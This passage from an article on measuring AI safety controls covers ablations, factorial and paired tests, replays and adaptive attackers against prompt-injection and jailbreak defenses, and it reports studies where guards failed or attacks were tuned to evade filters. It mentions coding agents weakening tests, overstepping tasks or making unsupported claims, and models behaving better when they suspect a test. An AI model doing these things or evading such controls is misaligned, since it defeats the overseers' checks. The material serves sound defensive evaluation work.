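Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also surveyed 19 layered defenses against prompt injection. Sixteen removed or isolated components to measure their contribution, and five tried a different model in one stage. None made a stage always give the same answer, and none reported what share of the traffic reaching a later stage was attacks. Only one fully explained what happened to a stage's traffic after the stage was removed.

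*ADR* (2026) describes a system that Uber uses to detect attacks on its AI agents. A cheap first stage dismisses sessions that look harmless, and a slower model investigates the rest. When the researchers removed the first stage and sent every session to the slower model, the share of attacks detected rose from 67% to 80%, but false alarms rose from zero to two and the cost per task rose by 29%. So the first stage lets some attacks through, and its purpose is to save money and avoid false alarms. *Spider-Sense* (2026) found something similar in another agent defense, where removing a coarse first check largely preserved safety but made the system much less efficient. An ablation table that lists only attack success would make such stages look pointless or harmful.

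The BARBICAN results come from one system, built by the group that tested it, and the project's own generator wrote 82% of the prompts. Many prompts are near-copies of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 25,000 distinct prompts would. On a separate set of prompts, the gateway caught only 31% of attacks and wrongly blocked 18% of harmless inputs. The tests classified fixed prompts rather than running agents through tasks, so they can't show what an attacker would do after learning that the arbitrator was off.

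The argument for the bound holds for any system that meets its assumptions, although the number 152 is specific to this test set. There is also some evidence from SafeHarness, an independent system among the 19 defenses. It calls a language model only after a text pattern has matched, and it flags an input if either check finds a problem, so the model's answer can't change the flag. The model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, which may still help.

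### Testing combinations

Most ablations change one control at a time. For example, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, tested a system that restricts which options a financial agent can put in front of its user. Attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time with every control on. Removing a rule that enforces diversity among the options raised this to 57.3%, while removing an "exploration quota" left it at 45.3%. The quota may do nothing, or another control may cover for it, and this kind of experiment can't tell the difference. (Two stricter variants brought attack success down to zero by blocking every run.)

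A factorial design tests combinations of controls. The simplest has two controls and four combinations, like the table for filters A and B in the previous section. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) gives the statistician Frank Yates's definitions. A factor's main effect is the average of its effects with and without the other factor, and the interaction is half the difference between those two effects. Filter A removes 30 points without B and 4 with it, so its main effect is 17 points, the same as its Shapley value. The interaction is −13 points, so each filter removes fewer points when the other is running.

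*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three layers around a chatbot that looks up documents. The first layer screens the user's input, the second labels the source of each text so that a retrieved document can't override the operator's instructions, and the third checks the output. Averaged over three models, attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time with no layers and 11.3% with all three.

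| Layer | Points removed when added first | Points removed when added last |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | 27.2 | 11.1 |
| Source labeling | 19.6 | 15.4 |
| Output checks | 32.8 | 20.2 |

Input screening is better than source labeling if the company can have only one of them, but source labeling is harder to replace when all the layers are running. If the company had tested each layer only on its own, it would have chosen the wrong one to retire.

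The abstract states that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual contributions. In percentage points this is false, because the individual contributions add up to 79.6 and the full stack removes 60.1. The comparison comes out differently in proportions. The layers let through 62%, 73% and 54% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Multiplying the attack success rate without the layers by these three shares predicts a rate of about 17% for the full stack, and the real rate was lower. Whether controls seem to help or hinder one another can therefore depend on whether the evaluator uses percentage points or proportions, so a paper that reports an interaction should state the scale.

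In the study, the full stack wrongly blocked 4.8% of harmless queries, while input screening alone blocked 5.1%. This difference is hard to explain, because adding layers shouldn't let through queries that the first layer blocks. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that source labeling leaves fewer injections for the output checks to handle, but harmless queries contain no injections. The test set had only 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries, and the attacker knew nothing about the defenses.

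In *NRT-Bench*, the simulated control room, a full factorial test of one model in one scenario would take up to 36,864 attack sessions. Its operators can switch ten guardrail layers on or off, including a signature check on incoming messages, a two-person rule for serious actions and a lock on critical alarms. One of the ten only turns on the other nine, which leaves up to 512 combinations to test at 72 sessions each.

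The published experiment instead compared all the layers off with all of them on. It also varied whether the plant started in normal operation or in an accident and whether an AI safety advisor was present, testing every combination. The table gives the share of sessions in which the attacker made the plant lose a critical safety function.

| Start | Advisor | GPT-5.4-mini, guardrails off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off → on |
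|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Absent | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Normal | Present | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Accident | Absent | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
| Accident | Present | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |

On average, the guardrails lowered attack success by 6.9 points with GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. But even with GPT-5.4-mini, they raised it by 5.6 points when the plant started in an accident and the advisor was absent. In normal operation, the guardrails helped that model much more when the advisor was present. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the advisor sometimes made the results worse, and the logs recorded it approving many requests from attackers posing as someone in authority.

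These numbers are noisy, since 5.6 points is only four sessions out of 72. The attacker also wrote new messages for each model, so part of the difference between the models may be luck.

The benchmark has no published results for individual layers. Its paper credits the alarm lock with keeping one type of attack, which tries to hide pressure alarms, below 15% for both models. But that figure includes sessions with all ten layers off, so it can't show what the lock contributes. Even those sessions have some protection, because a fixed action classifier and a simulated human approval step are always running.

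Evaluators can save money by switching off several controls together, but this measures only the controls' combined effect. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested an assistant that operates business software. They disabled its permission filter, input validation and confirmation step together. In 25 trials, two changes to the wrong record went through, compared with none when the controls were on. The software's backend checks stayed on and caught most of the other violations. The assistant completed 17 tasks without the three controls and 23 with them, partly because validation errors had helped the model correct its mistakes. Sohail and Haider left testing the removal of each control separately to future work, so their results don't show which of the three prevented the two errors.

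A fractional factorial design is another way to save money. It tests only a balanced selection of the combinations, so some effects can't be separated, which statisticians call aliasing. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used one to study five changes to a small language model. With 16 of the 32 combinations, the measured effect of each change was mixed with the joint effect of the other four. Repeating the runs reduced the noise but couldn't separate the two, so Sengupta had to assume that such joint effects were small to interpret the results.

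That assumption is risky for safety controls that can replace one another. Suppose a company has three interchangeable filters, and attacks succeed 40% of the time with none of them and 8% with one, two or all three. Averaged over all eight combinations, each filter lowers attack success by 8 points. An evaluator who tests only the four combinations with an odd number of filters gets 8% in each and concludes that all three filters are useless. Another evaluator, who tests the four combinations with an even number, finds that each filter lowers attack success by 16 points. Both designs are balanced and use half the combinations, but only the second includes the case with no filters.

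### Safety that comes from training

Refusal training cannot be switched off, because it is part of the model's weights. The ablations above therefore leave the model's refusals in place and measure what other controls add to them. To measure the refusals themselves, an evaluator has to compare the model with another one, such as a version from before safety training or a version trained to comply with every request. The other model may differ in capability as well as in safety.

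Suppose the email agent's safety-trained model attempts 10% of planted instructions and completes 80% of its attempts, so it takes harmful actions in 8% of tasks. An earlier version of the model attempts 40% but is less skilled with the email tools and completes only 50% of its attempts, so it takes harmful actions in 20% of tasks. The apparent reduction is 12 points. If the earlier version had been as skilled as the safety-trained one, it would have taken harmful actions in 32% of tasks (0.40 × 0.80) and the reduction would have been 24 points, so the difference in skill hides half of the training's effect.

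The error can also go the other way. If safety training makes a model worse at using tools, some of the fall in harmful actions comes from lost skill. The effect of capability on an attack's difficulty isn't always predictable, either. Ahmed and colleagues note that a model that follows instructions more reliably also follows injected instructions more reliably. An evaluator can reduce the confusion by counting attempts separately from completed actions and by giving both models the same harmless tasks to compare their skills.

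In some cases, the evaluator can get around the problem by replacing the model with a simple program that always complies, then measuring how many attacks the other controls stop. Maiorano's imitation services worked this way. They had no safety training and returned whatever the attack asked for unless a control blocked it. When he put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same phrase filter, the share of attacks blocked didn't change, so the model's safety training made no measurable difference behind that filter. The training might still stop many attacks with the filter off, but Maiorano didn't test that.

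Logs from inside the system can sometimes show which control stopped an attack, without replacing anything. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) records whether the model went along with an attack separately from whether the agent carried it out. In one setup the model complied with every attack but none got through, so all the protection came from the software around the model. Logs are less helpful when the model refuses, because the attack never reaches the later controls and they can't show whether those controls would have stopped it.

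The most direct experiment is to train the model twice, with and without the safety training, keeping the data and computing budget the same. Sengupta's study, which tested ordinary model components rather than safety training, needed 32 training runs for 16 combinations because each was repeated to show how much results vary by chance. One of the changes also tripled the model's total number of parameters, so its benefit may have come partly from the extra capacity. These models had only about 50 million active parameters, and the same experiment on a frontier model would cost vastly more, so evaluators will usually have to work with whatever versions the developer already has.

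## Paired tests of the same task with and without the control

Some tasks are much harder to do safely than others, so comparing runs with and without a control can be misleading if one group has more of the hard tasks. A paired test avoids this by giving the system each task twice, once with the control on and once with it off.

Suppose an agent causes harm in 50% of tasks without a control and in 45% with it. If an evaluator uses a different set of 100 tasks for each condition, chance will typically move the measured difference by about 7 percentage points, enough to hide the real difference of 5. If both conditions use the same 100 tasks and the control changes the outcome of only five, the typical error falls to about 2 points. The other 95 tasks end the same way in both conditions, so the measured difference depends only on the five discordant pairs, in which the agent causes harm under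 one condition but not the other.

An agent may fail a task on one run and pass it on the next, and pairing doesn't remove this randomness. When Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, repeated an automated search for attacks with five random seeds, the number of findings ranged from 0 to 16. Evaluators should therefore run each task several times in each condition. They can also compare runs of the same task without the control to see how many outcomes change by chance.

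### Hazard present or absent, control on or off

To count false blocks, evaluators also need to test the control when nothing is wrong. This gives a two-by-two design:

| | Control off | Control on |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | Harm that the rest of the system allows | Harm that the control misses |
| Hazard absent | Ordinary performance | Performance after any false blocks |

The difference across the top row is the harm the control prevents, and the difference across the bottom row is the useful work lost because of it. The left column is also a check on the test. If the system does no more harm with the hazard than without it, the hazard isn't working, and the test can't measure what the control prevents.

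In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) filled all four cells for several guardrails around a simulated household robot. They used 300 unsafe instructions, each disguised by five kinds of jailbreak, and 300 safe ones. The table gives some of their results with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions.

| Guardrail | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe tasks completed |
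|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the robot's plan as text | 21.2% | 53.0% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it intercepted 91% of the safe instructions. With RoboSafe, the robot failed 89% of the safe tasks, compared with 35% without a guardrail.

These safe and unsafe instructions came from separate lists, so they may differ in ways unrelated to danger, such as vocabulary. A guardrail could do well by reacting to those differences. Researchers can prevent this by building both rows from the same task. *CAPSafe* (2026), for example, makes the same action safe or unsafe by changing only the relevant properties of an object, such as whether a stove burner is hot when a robot wipes it. *PlanGuard* (2026) changes either the instruction or one feature of the environment and keeps the other fixed.

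Even a small change can make a scene look odd, and a control may react to the oddness. To check for this, *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds a third scene, the "null trap". In one example, a robot has to clear a desk. In the "trap" scene, one object supports a heavy one, which falls if the robot moves the support. In the null trap, the heavy object stands beside the support, so the layout is just as unusual but the same movement is harmless. A control that stops the robot equally often in both scenes is reacting to the layout, not the danger.

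Liu and colleagues kept a set of scenes only if the trap stayed stable for 30 seconds without the robot, the robot's action caused harm in the trap scene but not in the others, and all five volunteers found the layouts plausible. Across five robot policies, the trap scenes raised the rate of hazardous actions to 83.4% on average. A guard trained on such scenes lowered the rate by an average of 76.3 percentage points in simulation, and the robots still completed more than 77% of tasks in the safe scenes.

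Paired results can also be split into familiar and unfamiliar hazards. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that checks a self-driving system's commands against five rules, such as stopping at red lights, and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest permitted one. They used 100 matched pairs of simulated routes. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard on the same road, but one used objects and layouts like those in training, while the other changed their appearance and arrangement.

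| Scenes | Routes completed cleanly, guard off → on | Driving score, guard off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 70.7% → 81.3% | 79.5 → 80.0 |
| Familiar | 93.3% → 92.3% | 90.2 → 86.7 |

The guard helped in unfamiliar scenes and slightly hurt performance in familiar ones. It reduced collisions with pedestrians from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, but the car drove too slowly more often and ran out of time on more routes. The driving score penalizes stalling as well as crashing, so it barely rose even in unfamiliar scenes. The 1-point drop in clean routes in familiar scenes could be chance, but on a second benchmark of familiar driving the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. Testing only familiar scenes would have shown this slight harm and missed the guard's benefit.

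### What to keep the same

In their main comparison, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the driving system only with the control on. They took the figures without it from a public leaderboard, for the same system under the same test protocol. This is reasonable, but differences in hardware or software could account for part of the gap. Running both conditions themselves would have removed that doubt.

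A paired test, like any ablation, should keep everything except the control the same. For an agent, that includes its files, accounts, message history and tool permissions. The model version is hard to keep fixed when testers use a model through a provider's API, because the provider may change it without notice. Alternating runs with and without the control helps, since any change then affects both conditions about equally. Using the same random seed for both runs also helps where the provider allows it, but only until the control changes what the model reads.

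Tools can unintentionally differ between conditions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested "symbolic guardrails", ordinary program code that checks an agent's actions against explicit rules. One rule is that an airline agent may cancel a ticket only for its owner. The guardrail needs the user's identity to check this, so the cancellation tool has an extra field when the guardrail is on. In one benchmark, 6 of 16 tools changed in this way, which may itself change how a model acts.

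The retry budget is the number of times an agent may try again after a block. It applies only when the control is on, but it affects the result because a larger budget gives the agent more chances both to find a safe method and to get a harmful action past the control. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), agents that operate a desktop computer could revise a blocked action twice before the run ended as a failure.

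The grader should apply the same standard in both conditions, preferably without knowing which one it is grading. Hiding the condition is hard when the control leaves traces in the record of the run. An evaluator can sometimes remove these traces, or grade only the final state of the files and accounts.

### A paired test of a coding agent

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) ran a large paired test of a control that consists entirely of instructions. They derived 15 rules, such as not weakening a test to make it pass, from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. Before the agent uses a tool, it loads the rules relevant to its current work. The rules don't block anything, so the agent can ignore them.

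The researchers gave Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 new tasks. Each combined legitimate steps with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent did every task three times with the rules and three times without them, each time in a fresh container with an identical copy of the same software project. Three reviewers judged all 600 runs. A run counted as abnormal if, for example, the agent went beyond the task, damaged the project or made claims it couldn't support.

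Abnormal runs fell from 207 out of 300 to 80, or from 69.0% to 26.7%. The reviewers also judged how the rules had affected each of the 300 runs that used them:

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Prevented abnormal behavior without losing useful work | 100 |
| Prevented abnormal behavior but lost useful work | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Lost useful work only | 25 |
| Introduced abnormal behavior only | 6 |
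| Introduced abnormal behavior and lost useful work | 1 |

The rules made 129 runs safer and 7 less safe, and 55 runs lost useful work. Most of the safety gain therefore didn't come from the agent doing less. The overall completion rate understates the lost work. The number of runs in which the agent finished all the legitimate work fell by only 21, from 147 to 126, which is small enough to be chance. This drop may be smaller than 55 because the rules helped some other runs finish, or because some of the 55 wouldn't have finished even without the rules.

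The labels in the table depend on judgment, because a run with the rules has no obvious match among the three runs of the same task without them. The labels imply a net improvement of 122 runs, close to the measured drop of 127. A more serious concern is that the rules appeared in the record, so the reviewers could tell which runs used them. The reviewers agreed closely, but they could all have shared the same bias.

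Every task also contained a planted problem, so the study shows how much harmless work the agent abandons around a problem, but not how often the rules interfere with tasks that have no such problem. Dai and Wang did not test a placebo either, such as equally long instructions about something irrelevant. Some of the benefit might come from any text that tells the agent to be careful.

### After the first block

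Two runs of the same task, one with the control and one without, can be compared step by step only until the control first intervenes. After that, the agent with the control has read an error message that the other agent never saw. It may try again, give up, or reach the same harmful result by another route.

Suppose the email agent from the earlier example would take 80 harmful actions without its filter. The filter catches the planted instruction in 75 of these cases, but in 15 of those 75 the agent reads a copy of the instruction in an attachment and follows it. The agent still takes 20 harmful actions, 5 from instructions the filter missed and 15 from the attachments. The filter therefore prevented only 60 harmful actions, although its log shows 75 successful blocks.

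Logs can also understate a control's effect. Wang and colleagues tested RoboGuard, a guardrail that sends unsafe plans back to the robot for revision. They counted interventions in only 18% of attacked runs, yet the share of attacks that ended in harm fell by 24 points, from 47.7% to 23.9%. At least 6 points of that fall must have come from something other than the counted interventions. The guardrail may have influenced plans in ways that weren't counted as interventions, or the runs may have differed for another reason.

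Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's results show how changes can cancel out. They took ordinary desktop tasks that their agent could already complete and added a hazard to each environment without changing the instruction. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history the agent should leave alone. They ran 45 such tasks with and without a guard model that reviewed every action.

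| Outcome | Guard off | Guard on |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after too many blocks | – | 2 |

The number of safe completions didn't change, but three of the 45 tasks had different outcomes with the guard. One unsafe run became safe, and the guard stopped another unsafe run and a run that had succeeded without it. Three changes are too few to show that the guard helps, especially since the agent's own randomness could produce them.

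The same guard model had correctly classified 79.9% of individual actions in a separate test, though it did much worse on actions from the tasks with added hazards. Accuracy on single actions therefore poorly predicts how much harm a guard prevents over a whole task.

### Whole runs and replays

Comparing whole runs captures all of a control's effects, including retries and abandoned work, so it is the right comparison for a company that wants to know how deploying the control will change its failure rate. But long runs accumulate random differences, and a difference in the final result doesn't show which block caused it.

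A replay reduces this noise by starting both branches from the same moment. The evaluator records a run, restores the state just before a decision, and lets the agent continue from there with and without the control's intervention. For one decision:

effect of the block = share of continuations that end in harm after the original action − share that end in harm after the block

The evaluator has to rerun the agent from its original action, because an agent that gets a second chance sometimes avoids the failure without any help. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call this rerun a "paired placebo". They studied agents that made honest mistakes while handling refunds and stock for a simulated retailer. Another model proposed one replacement action, and the original agent then continued five times from that action and five times from its own. They credited the proposal with the difference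 in success rates.

They also tested live supervisors, which could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before it happened. The supervisors watched 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed, without knowing which were which. When a supervisor interfered with a good run, the replay measured whether it had done damage, so a false alarm counted as more harmful if it ruined the task than if the agent recovered. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best models at diagnosing failures afterward but the weakest of the five live supervisors, so a company can't assume that a model that finds mistakes in old logs will prevent them.

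A replay is valid only if the two branches really share a past. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, requires the branches to preserve the user's messages, the agent's responses, the tools' outputs and the state of the environment up to the branch point. *StateGuard* (2026) discards a branch if anything differs before the intervention. Canale and Soulis re-executed every recorded action and checked that each result matched exactly. This works in a simulation, but an evaluator can't unsend a real email or restore a website that someone else has changed. (Replaying traffic recorded from real users brings further difficulties.)

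Hong and colleagues used replay for a different purpose, to find out what their guardrails would have blocked without letting them affect the run. In the off condition, the guardrails recorded violations but didn't stop them. When a check needed information that the ordinary tool call lacked, the researchers followed these steps:

1. Pause the run when the agent calls the tool, and go back to the moment before it made that decision.
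2. Ask the model again, this time showing it the version of the tool with the extra field.
3. If the model makes the same call and fills in the extra field, use the answer to check for a violation.
4. Return to the same moment and continue the run with the original call.

If the model couldn't supply the missing information, the researchers counted the run as unsafe. If it chose a different action, they tried up to five times before recording the result as unknown. With GPT-5 as the airline agent, 20% of tasks were unsafe and 10% unknown, so by this measure the true violation rate could be between 20% and 30%. With the older GPT-4o, 52% were unsafe and none unknown.

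With the guardrail on, the violation rate was zero by definition, because the guardrail rejects any call that breaks its rules and the same rules were used for grading. This guarantees that the rules are followed, but it doesn't cover harms they don't describe. For an in-car assistant, Hong and colleagues also had the benchmark's own policy-following score, which a language model partly judges. By their own count, the guardrails removed violations in 21% of tasks, while the benchmark's score rose 14 points, from 83% to 97%. The two measures cover different rules, so they needn't agree, but the benchmark's score is better evidence because the guardrails didn't determine it.

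Hong and colleagues measured usefulness by comparing whole runs with and without guardrails. The in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with guardrails and 59% without. The airline agent running GPT-5 completed 70% with and 68% without, a difference of one task in 50. The error messages probably helped, since they explained what was wrong and let the agent try something else. A replay that stopped when an action was blocked would not have captured this benefit.

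### Edits that shouldn't change the answer

Pairing can also test whether a control reacts to danger or to some accidental feature of the test. The evaluator changes one feature of an input without changing the correct decision (a counterfactual edit), then checks whether the control's decision changes.

In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) applied this to models that approve or block an agent's next action. They chose 64 recorded steps from a prompt-injection benchmark, half safe and half unsafe. In every step, an "information" tag surrounded text that an attacker had inserted earlier. The tag didn't show whether the next action was safe, because an agent may read an injected instruction and still continue its proper task.

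Each step had four edited versions. The first replaced the tag with one that described the text as untrusted external content. The second replaced the tool's name with a meaningless code but kept its description. The third made both changes. The fourth was a placebo that changed only the spacing of the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each version three times, for 960 judgments including the originals.

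| Edit | Change in share of steps blocked |
|---|---|
| New tag | −8.33 points |
| Coded tool name | +11.46 points |
| Both | −2.60 points |
| Placebo | −1.56 points |

Subtracting the placebo's effect leaves −6.77 points for the new tag and +13.02 for the coded name. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so all these changes come from false blocks. The reported accuracy figures imply that it wrongly blocked 53% of the safe steps in their original form, 36% with the new tag and 76% with the coded tool names. The same guard would therefore look much more or less disruptive depending on which tags and tool names the benchmark's designers chose.

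The effect didn't carry over to other guards. The new tag changed GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking rate by 0.00 points, and the coded names changed it by 1.04 points. TS-Guard, a specialized guard model, changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps when given the new tag. The paired edits gave no sign that Luna was relying on the tag's wording, even though before the experiment it had blocked safe steps with the tag about 10 points more often than safe steps without it.

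The edits may not have kept everything else the same. The new tag states more clearly that the text is untrusted, and a tool with a meaningless name may reasonably seem riskier. Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't have blinded reviewers check that the original and edited steps deserved the same decision. Their results therefore show that Haiku is sensitive to these edits, but not that its reaction is a mistake. The 64 steps also weren't a random sample, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere in the benchmark.

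### When the model suspects a test

All these designs assume that the system behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well in both conditions, leaving the control little to prevent. Suppose the email agent's filter reduces harmful actions from 8% to 2% in real use. If the model recognizes half of the test tasks as tests and ignores every planted instruction in them, the rates fall to 4% and 1%. The measured reduction is 3 percentage points instead of 6, although the risk ratio is still 0.25. If the model recognizes every task, both rates are zero and the filter appears to have no effect.

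The error can also favor the control, because a warning from the filter might make the model suspicious. If the model recognizes half of the tasks with the filter off but three-quarters with it on, the measured rates of harmful actions are 4% and 0.5%. The filter seems to stop 88% of them, when it really stops 75%.

Failure rates alone can't show whether a model recognized the test. Anthropic's system card reports a 0.07% success rate for computer-use attacks on Fable 5.1, both with and without the probes. The model may have resisted the attacks, but a model that had recognized the test would also produce two equally low rates.

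Realistic tasks make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan kept the user instructions ordinary and hid the hazard in the state of the computer, and Liu and colleagues asked volunteers whether their scenes were plausible. But a scene that seems natural to a person may contain clues that a model notices, such as an unusually tidy inbox or a made-up company name. Evaluators can look for suspicion in the model's written reasoning and report how often it appears in each condition, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

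A replay can avoid some of the problem by inserting the harmful action directly and checking whether the control stops it. Like Maiorano's simple program that always complied, this doesn't depend on the model choosing to misbehave. It measures how often the control catches a harmful action once the agent attempts it. The evaluator still needs to know how often the agent would attempt one in real use, which is hard to measure if the model behaves differently in tests.

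## Tests with attackers who adapt to the control

Many tests of safety controls use a fixed attack set, a list of attacks written before the control was known and reused unchanged. Such a set takes little effort to use and makes it easy to pair runs with and without the control. But it usually overstates what a new control can do, because a real attacker who gets blocked can change the attack. Hossain and colleagues' filter, for example, stopped most standard prompt injections but hardly any from an attacker who knew its contents.

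Developers often train or tune a control on published attacks, so testing it on similar ones partly measures memorization. Published attacks are also a biased sample, because people collected them for having worked on earlier systems without the control. The failure rate with the control off therefore starts high, and almost any new obstacle will block some of the attacks.

In mid-2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 to stop a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed a known weakness, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long an attacker would need to find another.

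### What a fair comparison requires

An adaptive attacker knows or learns about the control and changes the attack to get past it. The test needs such an attacker both with the control on and with it off, because a determined attacker would also do better against a system without it. Suppose an evaluator runs the email agent through 1,000 attacked tasks in each condition, using either an old list of malicious emails or emails that an attacker has tuned by trial and error.

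| Emails used without the filter | Emails used with the filter | Harmful actions, off → on | Apparent effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list | Old list | 80 → 20 | 60 prevented |
| Old list | Tuned against the filter | 80 → 170 | 90 added |
| Tuned against the filter | The same emails | 175 → 170 | 5 prevented |
| Tuned against the unfiltered agent | Tuned against the filter | 200 → 170 | 30 prevented |

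The filter is the same in every row. Only the last row gives the attacker the same opportunity in both conditions, so 30 is the right answer for this attacker. In the third row, the attacker weakened the emails to get them past the filter, so they work less well on the unfiltered agent than emails written for it. A fixed set of attacks can therefore make a control look worse than it is if people wrote those attacks to beat that control.

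The attacker should know how the control works, because designs leak and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error. The attacker should also optimize its attacks separately for each condition. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) is a good example of both. Its attacker knows each defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights, and refines the attacks separately against each defense for up to ten rounds. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an informed attacker against all but one of their safeguards, and reported that they couldn't attack that one adaptively within their budget.

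Attackers also need the same number of attempts with and without the control. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once in 39.5% of scenarios with 50 attempts and in 86.6% with 200. If testers made 200 attempts without the control and only 50 with it, a control that does nothing would seem to lower the attacker's success rate by 47 percentage points.

The same number of attempts can take different amounts of effort. A filter may reject an email in a second, while an unfiltered agent takes several minutes to finish its task. The evaluator should count whatever limits real attackers. That may be attempts if the operator bans accounts after a few blocks, and hours or money otherwise. Feedback also matters, because an attacker who can see a filter's confidence score learns something from every failure. Most deployed filters don't reveal this score.

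Finally, the evaluator should set the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise, testers may continue until they break the control or stop when the results look good, depending on which outcome they want. A simple rule is to stop each scenario, in both conditions, at the first success or after 200 attempts.

Some well-known results don't meet these requirements. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on an agent running Vicuna-7B and six of them on one running a Llama 3 model. The attacker had full access to the agents and the defenses, and tuned an attack for each of 100 test cases. More than half of the attacks succeeded against each defense.

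Without any defense, attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Attack success on the Llama agent was more than 41 points higher with each defense than with none, probably because the researchers used the benchmark's original attacks on undefended agents and optimized attacks on defended ones, as in the second row of the email table. They wanted to show that attackers can get around the defenses, which didn't require optimized attacks on undefended agents. But without those attacks, the study can't show how much risk each defense removes.

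It does clearly show that some of the defenses stopped working. A trained detector flagged 61% of the original attacks on the Vicuna agent but only 1% of the optimized ones. On the Llama agent, its detection rate fell from 61% to 10%.

### Twelve defenses against a strong attacker

The most influential study of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using four families of attack: gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, automated search, and attacks by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defense, they chose the family that seemed most likely to work and put no artificial limit on computing power. They checked successful attacks by hand to make sure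 the attacks hadn't just fooled the grader.

Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defenses, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt so that the model focuses more on the user's own request. Fixed attacks on a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

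Separate detectors did little better. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the other, PIGuard. Against another defense, MELON, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Testing only with an uninformed attacker would therefore have understated the success rate by 19 percentage points.

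Nasr and colleagues warn that these numbers may not be comparable across defenses. They generally followed the procedure in each defense's original paper, so the benchmarks, models and definitions of success differ. PIGuard's 71% may mean it is a better detector than the others, but the study wasn't designed to compare them.

The study concentrates on success rates with each defense on, so it doesn't give a marginal risk reduction. It does limit what that reduction could be. Even if the same attacker always succeeded without the defense, the off rate couldn't exceed 100%, so:

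marginal risk reduction ≤ 100% − attack success rate with the control on

Against this attacker, MetaSecAlign can remove at most 4 percentage points of risk and PIGuard at most 29. This bound is useful because it doesn't require testing with the control off. It is uninformative when attacks rarely succeed with the control on, since a 2% success rate is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 98 points.

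On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated attacks can't yet replace people. They are probably right, but hundreds of people competing for a prize have very different resources from one search program. The comparison is therefore a good reason to include human attackers, but it doesn't reliably show how much better one person is than one program.

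### When a beaten control is still useful

A success rate above 95% shows that a well-resourced attacker can get past a control. It doesn't show how much work the control adds, or how many less capable attackers it stops. Nasr and colleagues state that they weren't studying how hard each defense is to break, and that detectors can still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

Suppose 1,000 attacks reach the email agent. Of these, 900 come from people who copy known emails, and the filter cuts their success rate from 8% to 2%. The other 100 come from attackers who adapt, and the filter cuts their success rate only from 60% to 58%. Overall, the filter reduces harmful actions from 132 to 76, or by 42%, even though it is almost useless against the attackers who adapt.

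That benefit may not last if a skilled attacker publishes an email that works, because the other 900 can copy it. Once everyone succeeds 60% of the time without the filter and 58% with it, the filter prevents only 20 harmful actions, and 580 still occur. Prompt injection is especially vulnerable to copying because an attacker can reuse one text against many agents. How quickly a new attack spreads and how quickly the operator responds matter more than how many attackers can find one.

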